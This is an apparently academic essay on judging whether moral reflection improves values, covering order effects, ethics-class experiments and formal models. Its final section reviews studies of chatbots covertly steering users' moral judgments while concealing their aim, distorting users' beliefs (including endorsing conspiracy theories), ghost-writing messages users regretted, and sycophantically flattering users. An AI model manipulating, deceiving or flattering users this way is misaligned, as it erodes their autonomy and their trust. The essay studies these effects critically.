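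Her taste for bacon may affect how she looks at those facts too, so Ambardekar puts more hope in reflecting with other people. In one experiment, researchers showed participants their own arguments but said they were someone else's. More than half of those who believed this rejected the arguments. People also do better in groups. In a well-known test of three short puzzles, 83% of people working alone got at least one wrong, but nobody in groups of three or more did.

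The puzzles have answers that people can recognize once someone explains them, and it isn't clear that moral questions do. Ambardekar's moral examples are the abolition of slavery in the British colonies and the criminalization of untouchability in India, but we count these as successes because we already think that slavery and untouchability are wrong. He argues only that Kornblith hasn't shown social reflection to be unreliable, not that it is reliable overall.

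Science is further evidence for Ambardekar's view. A review of *Hilary Kornblith, Scientific Epistemology* points out that much scientific knowledge seems to come from intense reflection, which is puzzling if reflection adds so little. Ambardekar can explain this, because scientists submit their reasoning to rivals and reviewers who want to find mistakes in it.

Kornblith's challenge therefore works well against people who trust a moral view because they have thought about it alone for a long time. It also makes contact with critics more important. But it doesn't affect Grimm's reason for valuing reflection. Even if Ruth could get more accurate moral views by copying a wise neighbour, she might reasonably want to hold views she had worked out herself.

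### The convert who approves

Nora joins a commune whose leader keeps new members short of sleep, stops their letters home, and praises them when they confess a doubt and give it up. Before she joined, she loved her sister and enjoyed arguing. A year later, she thinks her sister is spiritually dead and arguing is a vice. She believes her values have improved.

Nora's approval is poor evidence that her conversion was an improvement, because the conversion changed what she approves of. This is the *self-ratification problem*. Suppose half of all dramatic changes in people's values are improvements, and 95% of people approve of their change afterwards, whether or not it was an improvement. Nora's approval then leaves the chance that hers was an improvement at 50%, the same as before we asked her. We need a test that people are more likely to pass after a good change than after a bad one.

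A change can be an improvement even if the earlier self would have disapproved of it. Requiring the earlier self's approval would rule out Nora's conversion, which would have appalled her before it happened. But it would also rule out Ian's change, which was an improvement, because at 13 he would have jeered at the boy he became. A slaveholder who comes to see that race is no reason to ignore someone's suffering may also reach a view he once despised. Under this requirement, people could improve only in ways they already appreciated.

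It helps to ask whether the earlier self would have accepted the method, rather than the result. Before visiting the pig farm, Ruth could have agreed that seeing a farm is a fair way to learn about farming, without knowing what she would conclude. Nora would not have agreed to go without sleep until she stopped objecting. This test leaves much more room for moral learning, but Ian at 13 might have rejected every method that could have helped him. The earlier self may also be too trusting and accept a bad method, for instance if the commune calls it a retreat.

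Lenman suggests a different test, whether we still hold a judgment after learning what caused it. He imagines feeling a vague moral unease that a friend often cycles to work, then learning that a hypnotist has made him feel disgust whenever he meets the word "often". He would surely stop trusting the feeling. But learning that people love children partly because humans evolved to have few offspring and look after them doesn't make him care about children any less.

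This test is better because it can expose a bad influence without ruling out views that the earlier self would have hated. Suppose people still approve of 90% of improvements after the test, but only 30% of other changes. If half of all changes are improvements, a change they still approve of has a 75% chance of being an improvement.

Nora may pass the test anyway. The leader who caused her change of view also taught her that exhaustion breaks down the false self, so when we tell her about the effects of losing sleep, she says that this is what let her see the truth.

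Bernard Williams proposed a principle for political power that addresses how to tell improvement from mere change. As Aytac (2022) states it in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power shouldn't count if that power produced the acceptance. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, explains that Williams turned this into the question of whether people under a regime would still accept it if they were not subject to force.

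Nora believes that the leader deserves her obedience, but he produced this belief by controlling her sleep and letters, so by Williams's principle it doesn't support his authority. The principle applies only to beliefs that justify the power that produced them, so it doesn't discredit most of what people learn as children. Ruth's parents had power over her when they taught her that cruelty is wrong, but that belief doesn't justify their power. For the same reason, the principle barely applies to Daniel, who wanted Ruth to condemn farms, not to obey him. It can also be hard to say what Nora would believe without the leader's influence, since this depends on what else would have happened to her that year.

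The remaining repair is to ask whether the person can go back. If Nora still has her savings and friends, and can spend six months with her sister, then her decision to return to the commune is some evidence that her views have improved. Her staying is no evidence of that if the leader has made leaving impossible.

But being free to go back won't help if she has lost all wish to. Some good changes also can't be reversed. Ruth can't forget what she saw at the farm, and a new parent can't become childless again by changing their mind. A heavy drinker may sensibly ask a clinic not to let him out for a month. So we shouldn't require that a person be able to return to her old values. It is more reasonable to ask whether she can still reconsider, meaning that she remembers fairly what her old values were like, can talk to people who hold them, and could act on a change of mind.

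These repairs work better together than alone, because a leader who satisfied all of them would have to give up most of the usual methods of control. But a kinder commune could let its members sleep, explain its methods in advance and encourage visits home. Over several years, its members could gently persuade Nora that her sister doesn't matter, and Nora could still pass every test. To say that her values have become worse, we have to say that her sister does matter, which is a moral judgment and not a fact about how Nora changed.

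### When the criteria conflict

Ian's case shows that earlier approval can conflict with responsiveness to reasons. I think responsiveness should take priority, because a person's old view may have consisted largely in ignoring something important. But the earlier self's horror is still a good reason to examine a change more closely. We can ask what each self leaves out. At 15, Ian remembers why he found Mark's reactions funny, but he also takes account of Mark's distress, which he ignored at 13. Nora can't describe her sister's worries fairly after her conversion, though before it she could have described the attractions of the commune.

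Reflecting calmly can conflict with meeting the people a practice affects. Those who meet them are often upset by what they learn, and if they wait until they feel nothing, they may have forgotten part of it. It seems best to let them draw conclusions while upset and ask them to check those conclusions later, as Lenman's test of stability allows.

Ownership can conflict with reliability. If Ruth's neighbour has been right about most moral questions, Ruth might do better to adopt the neighbour's view of pork before she understands the reasons for it. She would be more likely to be right, but she wouldn't own the view. If a pig's life depends on her decision this afternoon, being right matters more than owning the view. If she has years to think, she can use the neighbour's opinion as a reason to look for what she has missed.

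A way of learning can also be effective and still be morally wrong. Lenman gives the example of slum tourism, which may teach visitors a lot about extreme poverty while treating poor people as a spectacle. A visitor's moral understanding could improve on such a trip, and she might learn from it that she shouldn't have gone.

### How realists, constructivists and subjectivists rank them

A realist puts reliability first and treats the other criteria mostly as evidence of it. Good information and capable critics matter because they help people find the truth, and a person's approval matters only if she is a good judge. Larmore holds that all reflection, including reflection about how to act, aims at knowledge of the reasons there are. On this view, the purpose of reflection is to respond to reasons, and ownership is worth little without that. The realist has the simplest account of Nora's case,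 since her values are worse if her sister matters and Nora no longer sees that. But the realist still needs the other criteria to find out whether this has happened.

Constructivists hold that a correct moral answer is whatever the right procedure leads to, so they can't choose the procedure by checking which one reaches the truth most often. Lenman's position is close to theirs. He compares moral inquiry to a political process in which people look for rules they can all accept and justify to one another. On this view, hearing from everyone affected is part of what makes an answer right. Lenman thinks he can talk about moral truth too, but only after he has explained good inquiry without appealing to it.

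Subjectivists give the most weight to endorsement and nearly as much to ownership. The self-ratification problem is especially serious for a strict subjectivist, because Nora now approves of her values and strict subjectivism has no other standard for judging them. An idealizing subjectivist can appeal to what Nora would approve of with full information and without the leader's pressure.

People who reject independent moral facts can still criticize how someone responds to the facts she knows. Valerie Tiberius, whom Lenman quotes, suggests standards such as empathy, imagination and courage. These standards could rest on an ideal of what a person should be like, so they wouldn't need to lead to an independent truth. Someone who knows that pigs suffer and refuses to imagine their suffering falls short of that ideal. But Ruth's butcher may have a different ideal, in which loyalty matters more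 than imagination.

### Ruth's three changes

The criteria give different verdicts on the three ways in which Ruth came to condemn factory-farmed pork.

| | Her colleague's argument | The farm visit | Daniel's film and threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| True information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calm | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Stake in the answer | Bacon, which pulled against the change | Bacon, which pulled against the change | Friendship, which pulled towards it |
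| Responsive to reasons | Yes | Yes, unless she was only disgusted | Partly |
| Opposing arguments | She tried several | None | None |
| Contact with those affected | None | She saw the sows | Only on misleading film |
| Ownership | Yes | Probably | No |
| Earlier approval of the method | Likely | Likely | No |
| Approval survives learning the cause | Likely | Likely, unless she was only disgusted | Unlikely |
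| Still able to reconsider | Yes | Yes | Only at the cost of a friend |

The table leaves out coherence because all three changes removed the same conflict between her views of dogs and pork. It also leaves out order because, to judge it, we would have to know what she would have thought if the butcher had reached her first.

The argument does best overall, but Ruth made it without meeting a pig or anyone who works with pigs. The farm visit and the argument have opposite strengths and weaknesses, so if she had done both, she could have used each to check the other. The argument would have given her a reason to think her reaction at the farm was more than disgust, and the visit would have shown her what "suffering" in the argument referred to.

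Daniel's method fails most of the tests, so Ruth has no good reason to trust her new judgment about pork yet, even if it is correct. Once she finds out about the film, she can visit a farm that is still open and ask her colleague for the arguments on the other side.

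## Do moral judgments settle, and does the order of reflection matter?

Nobody can find out what Ruth would have thought if the butcher had spoken to her before her colleague did, but researchers can give many people the same cases in different orders and compare their answers. They can also ask the same question again a week later, or look at what students buy for lunch after a class on the ethics of meat.

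### Order effects in philosophers

Philosophers might be expected to resist order effects better than most people, since many know the standard cases well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read a version of the trolley problem that involved flipping a switch to divert the vehicle. Half also read a version that involved pushing a hiker into its path, and the other half read one that involved dropping a person through a trapdoor.

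Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, they rated flipping the switch 3.2 if they read about it first and 4.2 if they read about pushing first. The order changed their ratings of pushing much less. As a result, 45% rated the two actions the same if they read about pushing first, but only 24% did if they read about the switch first.

Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Among the 99 professors of ethics in this comparison, 26% rated their two cases equally in one order and 56% did in the other. That group is too small to show that specialists are more easily swayed than other people, but there is no sign that they are unaffected by the order.

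The researchers also asked half the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, about twice as long as the others. Reflection changed their answers, since 39% of them rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected them just as much as it affected the others.

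Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800, or faced a similar choice about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when the same options described how many would be saved. Some may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the difference more reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because experts on such puzzles would know the numbers are meant to be exact.

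In 2012, the same two researchers found that order also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. That result did not hold up in the later study, where 59% accepted the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of order on judgments about cases is better supported, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed it.

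These results are awkward for Rawls's method because the philosophers' judgments would pass most of his tests for considered judgments. The philosophers were informed, probably calm, and had nothing to gain from either answer. A wish for consistency may even have strengthened the effect of order. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may feel that she should judge flipping the switch more harshly. Her views would then agree, but they would depend on which case she read first. A defender can fairly reply that 98 seconds is too short for a wide search. Someone following the method properly would go back to both cases and try them in the other order.

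On the trajectory view, these philosophers should check whether order swayed them, like Tom with his two books. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared groups, so they can't tell which philosophers would have answered differently in another order. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a similar objection to earlier research on wording. They tested four kinds of moral framing effect by giving the same people different wordings, and concluded that the evidence for the problem was stronger overall.

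### The same question a week later

Answers can also change for reasons other than order and wording. In one experiment, 288 adults, nearly all of them British, judged six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. About a week later, they judged the same dilemmas again with the characters' names changed. On an average dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating, by almost two points on a seven-point scale, and 14% of all participants switched sides, for instance from thinking the character should sacrifice the one person to thinking they shouldn't.

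These reversals seem to have been spread fairly widely, rather than coming mostly from a few people. If everyone had an independent 14% chance of switching sides on each of the six dilemmas, about 40% of people would never switch (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). The actual figure was 46%, which is close to that.

When 241 of the participants came back for a third round, those who had changed sides on a dilemma were more likely than others to change again. If they had changed their minds for good reasons, we would expect their new judgments to last. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

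Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about trolley-style dilemmas were about as stable as people's answers to two questionnaires about morality, which suggests that the judgments don't shift only because the dilemmas are strange. People may still hold steadier views about their own families or food. Some of the movement is probably measurement error, since an undecided person may choose 3 on a rating scale one week and 5 the next without changing her view.

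Rawls would discard hesitant judgments, which might remove much of the instability. The experiment with the six dilemmas can't test this, because the researchers didn't ask participants how confident they were. They could only look for signs that people had become more confident by the second round, and found no general move towards more extreme ratings. People may also misjudge how stable their opinions are. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, 40% of philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect, and order affected them no less than the others.

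So if someone seeking equilibrium finds that her views agree with one another one afternoon, that is weak evidence that she has settled anything. She should check again on another day. Principles can help, because a principle that fits dozens of her judgments doesn't depend much on how she felt about any one of them.

A trajectory theorist has to distinguish real changes of view from fluctuations. If Ruth condemns pork one Monday and accepts it the next, she may seem to have changed her view, but a third check might find her condemning it again. Helen, the hospice nurse, also changed her mind often, but she could say which patient had prompted each change and what she had learned.

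The same caution applies to surveys that developers use to learn how people want AI systems to make moral choices. According to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, people answer each question only once in most of these surveys, so the results can't show whose answers would change.

### What students bought after a class on meat

Researchers can use philosophy classes to look for changes that last. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,143 students in four large classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by James Rachels and discussed it for 50 minutes. Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. These students could also watch a film with footage from factory farms. The others read and discussed an article about giving to charity.

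Two of the researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected the students to buy less meat. Their collaborator Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because he had found that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors but report eating it about as much.

About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Many students seem to have cut back a little, and the researchers found only one who had clearly bought meat before the class and only vegetarian food after it.

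The results are uncertain, partly because the researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random and all the teachers in the meat group were vegetarians. A separate test with $10 restaurant vouchers found no effect: 10% of each group bought a vegetarian meal, though only a third of students used the voucher. In Scientific American, the psychologist Nina Strohminger said she could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups. She added that another nudge might reverse the change, if it was real.

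Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students, all of whom read Rachels. About half watched the film in class, and most of the teachers were not vegetarians. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between students who saw the film and those who didn't. The table shows, for both studies, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

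| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, class on meat | 52% | 45% |
| First study, class on charity | 52% | 52% |
| Second study, class with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second study, class without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second study, students not in the classes | 52% | 53% |

The fall among students who didn't see the film could be due to chance. If we include cheaper purchases, the share of their purchases that were meat fell from 30% to 25%, which is barely statistically significant. Receipts were available for only 57 of these students. So there is good evidence that reading and discussion changed opinions, but only weak evidence that they changed purchases without the film.

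Results differ on how long such changes last. The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from following their students for a year or more. They describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in which economics students bought less meat after a lesson on climate and health but had returned to roughly their old habits by the end of the year. However, in a trial with three years of data, students who had learned about meat and climate change ate less meat throughout, by 5.6 percentage points. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomized experiments in which people's intentions changed, sometimes by a lot, but their eating did not.

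It is also unclear why the students changed. After the first study, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while Cokelet and Singer thought reason played a bigger role. The second study makes the teachers' example a less likely explanation, because meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the teacher was a vegetarian. But classmates may have influenced each other. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did ranged from 5% to 79% across groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced the pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

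These are much like the ways Ruth changed her mind, through an argument, the sight of a farm and pressure from a friend. On the trajectory view, it matters which of them influenced a given student, and we can't tell that from average purchases.

The receipts raise a different problem for an equilibrium view. A student's judgments and principles might agree perfectly while what she buys conflicts with both, and checking only her views would not reveal this. In the second study, 35% of the larger purchases by students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical contained meat, compared with 50% for other students.

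### Rerunning reflection on a computer

A computer can restart the same reasoner from the same place, which no experiment on people can do. Researchers have done this with the formal model described earlier, which scores a person's theory and commitments. They invented 13,000 small topics and gave the model two random starting points for each, 26,000 in all. Whenever two revisions scored equally well, the program followed both.

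Just over half of the starting points led to a full equilibrium, meaning an outlook that had the highest possible score and whose theory implied all the commitments and nothing else. Of those starting points, 77% led to only one full equilibrium. From each of the other 23%, a reasoner that made no mistakes could reach different equilibria depending on how it broke ties.

Agreement was rarer when the starting points differed. Among pairs of starting points that each led to exactly one full equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one. But the process brought outlooks closer together overall, so the low rate of agreement doesn't show that reflection can end anywhere.

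Real topics would probably give more varied results. If a person can accept, reject or leave open each of seven sentences, there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 possible starting points, not counting the one with no views. A hundred sentences give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ starting points and many more chances for ties. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* includes versions of the model that consider only small revisions at each step, which is closer to how people think. These versions stopped short of the best outlook more often as the number of sentences grew.

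Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which simulated people consider cases one at a time, as Ruth does. When an intuition about a case conflicts with a person's rule, that person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or tolerate looser matches between rule and case. Two people who begin with the same rule and intuitions can choose differently and settle in different equilibria. Giving them shared intuitions, rules and strategies reduced the divergence but did not always prevent it. Since the simulated people never talked to one another, Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement largely through interaction.

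The simulations give us reason not to expect a unique equilibrium, though Rawls never promised one. They fit better with the view that several outlooks can be justified, and they support the trajectory theorist's interest in the points where paths divide. But nothing in either model makes one path morally better than another, so a trajectory theorist can't use the models to find out who chose well.

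### Testing for improvement

A change of view or behaviour does not show that someone's values improved. The students who bought less meat improved in this respect only if there was something wrong with what they bought before. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. That may well be right, but the researchers brought this moral judgment to the experiment. The receipts would have shown the same kind of change if a class had persuaded students to eat more meat.

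An experiment could come closer by testing whether a way of reflecting helps people tell good reasons from bad ones. Researchers would prepare material for and against eating pork, some of it sound and some of it flawed. Vegetarians and meat-eaters should both be able to recognize the flaws, such as a false statistic, an invalid inference or a misleading film like Daniel's. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one kind of material and to one way of reflecting on it, either the method being tested or the person's usual way.

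Suppose that, left to themselves, 30% of people change their minds after sound material and 30% after flawed material. One method raises both figures to 50%. A second method leaves the first figure at 30% and lowers the other to 10%. Only the second method has made people better at distinguishing good reasons from bad ones, even though fewer people change their minds with it.

The researchers should also ask everyone the same questions at least twice before the experiment begins, to learn how much their answers change without it. They should vary the order of the material. Some months later, they should tell people which material was flawed, ask them to judge again, and check what they buy. A method does well if people's conclusions depend on the quality of the reasons and not on their order, and if people still hold those conclusions after learning how they came to them.

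This would be better evidence of improvement than any of the studies above, but a person with terrible values could still pass, as Ruth might after her year in the slaughterhouse.

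## Can people tell when an AI conversation has improved their values?

It would be simpler to ask people whether their values have improved. Suppose Ruth spends an evening discussing pork with a chatbot, changes her mind, and says she is glad she did. Nora's approval of her conversion was poor evidence that her values had improved, because of the self-ratification problem. But Nora had spent a year under her leader's control, and someone who has talked to a chatbot for an evening may be a better judge of what happened.

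### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong for eight rounds of conversation. In each round, a participant read about someone behaving badly, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, and rated the behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The participant then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the behaviour again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. In the four control rounds, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

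If the participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for instance by mentioning the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, using points such as the harm to other people. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked one of the two at random. The researchers instructed the chatbot to sound neutral and never reveal its aim.

About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the cases again. Only 26 of them had given a first rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

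| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot moved people's ratings in both directions, and the changes lasted. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the chat. The chatbot had a weaker and less consistent influence on participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved.

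After each round, participants rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing they found it. They gave the persuasive chatbot and the one that talked about pets similar scores on both. These scores support the conclusion that people's impressions of a conversation were a poor guide to whether it had changed their moral judgments, though a study this small could have missed a slight difference. Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, which the scores don't show. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed it, and someone can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is arguing for something.

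### Chance, discussion or persuasion

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so *regression to the mean* could look like successful persuasion in both directions. As we saw earlier, many people change their rating of a moral dilemma within a week when nobody has tried to persuade them. Suppose a participant would usually give the manager a 6 but happens to give him an 8 today. The chatbot argues for leniency and her next rating is lower, but it would probably have been lower anyway. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The steady average for the unrelated chats doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

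Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute chat, but the ratings the chatbot targeted did. Regression to the mean is thus unlikely to explain the immediate shifts, though for leniency the difference from the controls was only just statistically significant.

The two-week result is less secure. Between the end of the chat and the follow-up, the control group's high ratings fell, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the groups had narrowed, so the chatbot's effect on leniency was smaller after two weeks than at first. The researchers don't report how far each group moved between the first rating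 and the follow-up, which we would need to know to tell how much of the effect remained.

The experiment also can't separate persuasion from ordinary moral discussion, because the control chats were not about morality. Someone who has condemned the manager harshly may sensibly soften after thinking for five minutes about why he did it, whoever brings up the reasons. The researchers even instructed the chatbot to aim for ratings that were "more justified and more reflective". It did some of what a good discussion partner does by raising considerations against each participant's first view.

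Two changes to the experiment would help. In some rounds, the chatbot could discuss the case without favouring either direction. In others, it could choose its direction at random, so that it sometimes pushed people away from the middle.

We also don't know whether the participants' judgments improved. The chatbot could argue for leniency toward the manager with one participant and for strictness with another, so it did not choose its side on the merits of the case. Both participants may still have moved closer to the correct view if it lies between their first ratings. A participant who later read the chatbot's instructions might take back her new rating or decide that the points about the manager were good anyway. Her reaction would be more informative than how much she liked the chatbot, but Teng and colleagues don't report asking participants how they reacted to the instructions.

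### Moral learning and distorted judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find out how often such conversations might distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers consider a value judgment distorted if it is not true to the person's own values, meaning the lasting principles that guide them rather than their passing preferences. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows that the forest matters ecologically, but a chatbot pressures them, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first.

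By this standard, a judgment can be undistorted and still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, so they don't ask whether those values are correct. This standard suits a subjectivist better than a realist, who would say a cruel person might be better off with less authentic values.

A transcript seldom shows what someone's deepest values are, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for distortion. They rated it "none" when a user asked what a good person would do about a friend in an abusive relationship, the chatbot asked what mattered to her, and she worked out her own answer. They rated it "moderate" when a user was torn between studying art and engineering, and the chatbot told him to listen to his parents, who favoured engineering. They rated it "severe" when users systematically handed over their moral judgment, for example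 by saying they trusted the chatbot's judgment more than their own. The rating was lower when a user argued back.

The researchers used a stricter test for distortion that had actually happened. The user had to adopt a value from the conversation and later regret or disown it because of the chatbot's influence. If the user had thought about the chatbot's view and felt it now represented their own values, the researchers counted this as "genuine moral learning", even if the user had changed position. Signs of learning included arguing back, feeling clearer, and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me".

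This is a reasonable description of ownership, and it fits Ruth's argument with her colleague well, in which she tried several replies before changing her mind. But she could also truthfully have told her colleague "you convinced me", because good arguments do convince people.

Requiring regret causes more trouble. If a chatbot, rather than her leader, had converted Nora, she would have no regrets, so her conversion would not count as distortion. If Ruth gave up pork for good reasons, missed bacon, and then complained that a chatbot had talked her into values that weren't hers, her change would count as distortion.

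The scheme also does not count a chatbot as distorting a user's values when it merely agrees with the user's own value judgments, even though agreement can make bad values worse. A chatbot could tell Victor every evening that he is right to put his own kind first, and the scheme would not treat this as distorting his values. If it also agreed that the minority in his town are lazy, that would count as a distortion of belief.

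One defence of Sharma and colleagues' scheme is that scoring users' values as right or wrong would have required the researchers to impose their own moral views. But the scheme can only detect distortion that people have recognized themselves, so it can't show whether people are good at recognizing it.

### Risky conversations and user approval

The main sample was about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers filtered out most of them, including purely technical ones, and had an AI model rate the rest. The table combines their results with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

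| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild potential for distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that distortion happened | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |

The first three rows measure risk, not harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the risk in seeing a doctor. Patients depend on doctors for medicines and for much of what they know about their own health, so a doctor could easily mislead them, but that doesn't mean most do. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot twenty times whether she has been fair to her sister may get twenty sensible answers. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they usually could not tell whether users accepted the chatbot's answers or whether those answers conflicted with the users' values.

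The ratings are also rough. In a test on 50 conversations, the AI model chose the same level as a human rater 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

In the riskier conversations about values, users typically asked for a verdict on a partner, a relative or themselves, and accepted it without arguing. Most of them were therefore more like Ruth if she asked a neighbour what to think about pork and simply accepted the answer. Teng and colleagues' participants were in a different position, because a chatbot was secretly steering them.

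To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 80% of the whole set got a thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Suppose 5% of rated conversations are risky, and 84% of those get a thumbs-up, compared with 80% of the rest. Then 5.2% of the conversations with a thumbs-up are risky, so knowing that a user approved would very slightly raise our estimate of the risk rather than lower it.

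This doesn't show that people like having their values distorted. Few users rate their conversations, those who do may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Users may also just like direct answers, which are sometimes appropriate.

Approval fell below average in conversations with signs that distortion of values or actions had already happened. This doesn't show that people can eventually tell, because a conversation counted as one of these cases only if the user expressed something like regret. We would therefore expect low approval however well people notice distortion. The result for values is especially weak because the researchers found no confirmed example on which to test their detection method, so nobody knows whether the cases it picked out were real.

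Distorted beliefs are a better test, because researchers can often check a belief against the facts without waiting for the user to regret it. Users' approval of these conversations stayed above average. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot endorsed and acted on them, for instance by ending relationships, and most kept believing them. If people often don't notice when a conversation gives them false beliefs, we shouldn't assume they would notice if it gave them worse values.

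The clearest regrets were about actions. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the chatbot wrote or coached them to write, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". They could see how the other person reacted and compare the message with what they would have written themselves. Unlike Nora, they may still have had their old values to judge the message by.

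### Chatbots that agree too much

In surveys of real conversations, people choose what to discuss and how. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to different chatbots at random. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a randomly assigned chatbot, either a sycophantic one, which tended to flatter users and take their side, or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot judged themselves to be more in the right, by about one point on the researchers' scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship.

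The experiment assigned people to chatbots at random, so people in the two groups had probably been in the right about equally often. At least one group must therefore have misjudged itself on average. The experiment alone doesn't show which, because the less agreeable chatbot could have been too critical.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, report that people in this and similar research trusted and preferred the sycophantic answers. In their own experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of a chatbot. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the chatbot to accept a wrong answer, and this version answered correctly 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. But participants found the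 accuracy-first version less respectful and satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions, but with only about 50 people per version, they could have missed a modest difference. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than people who talked to the ordinary one. Losing some confidence can be a sensible response to a good objection, so people may have rated poorly a conversation that helped them.

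*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. The ordinary chatbot in its experiment was measurably sycophantic, but on average it brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate on questions with right answers. There was little sign that users' preferences would push developers towards chatbots that distort judgment more. But the paper doesn't rule out worse effects on questions tied to people's identities, as many moral questions are. Agreement is also weaker evidence of improvement when answers can't be checked, since Ruth and her butcher could come to agree on a mistaken view.

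### Asking again later

This evidence makes approval at the end of a conversation a poor sign that someone's values have improved. Later approval could be a better sign, because by then people may have met other arguments and seen what follows from their new view, but hardly anyone has measured it. Teng and colleagues' participants repeated their new ratings after two weeks, but they may have endorsed those ratings or only remembered them. Sharma and colleagues could learn of later regret only if users told the chatbot about it in the same conversation.

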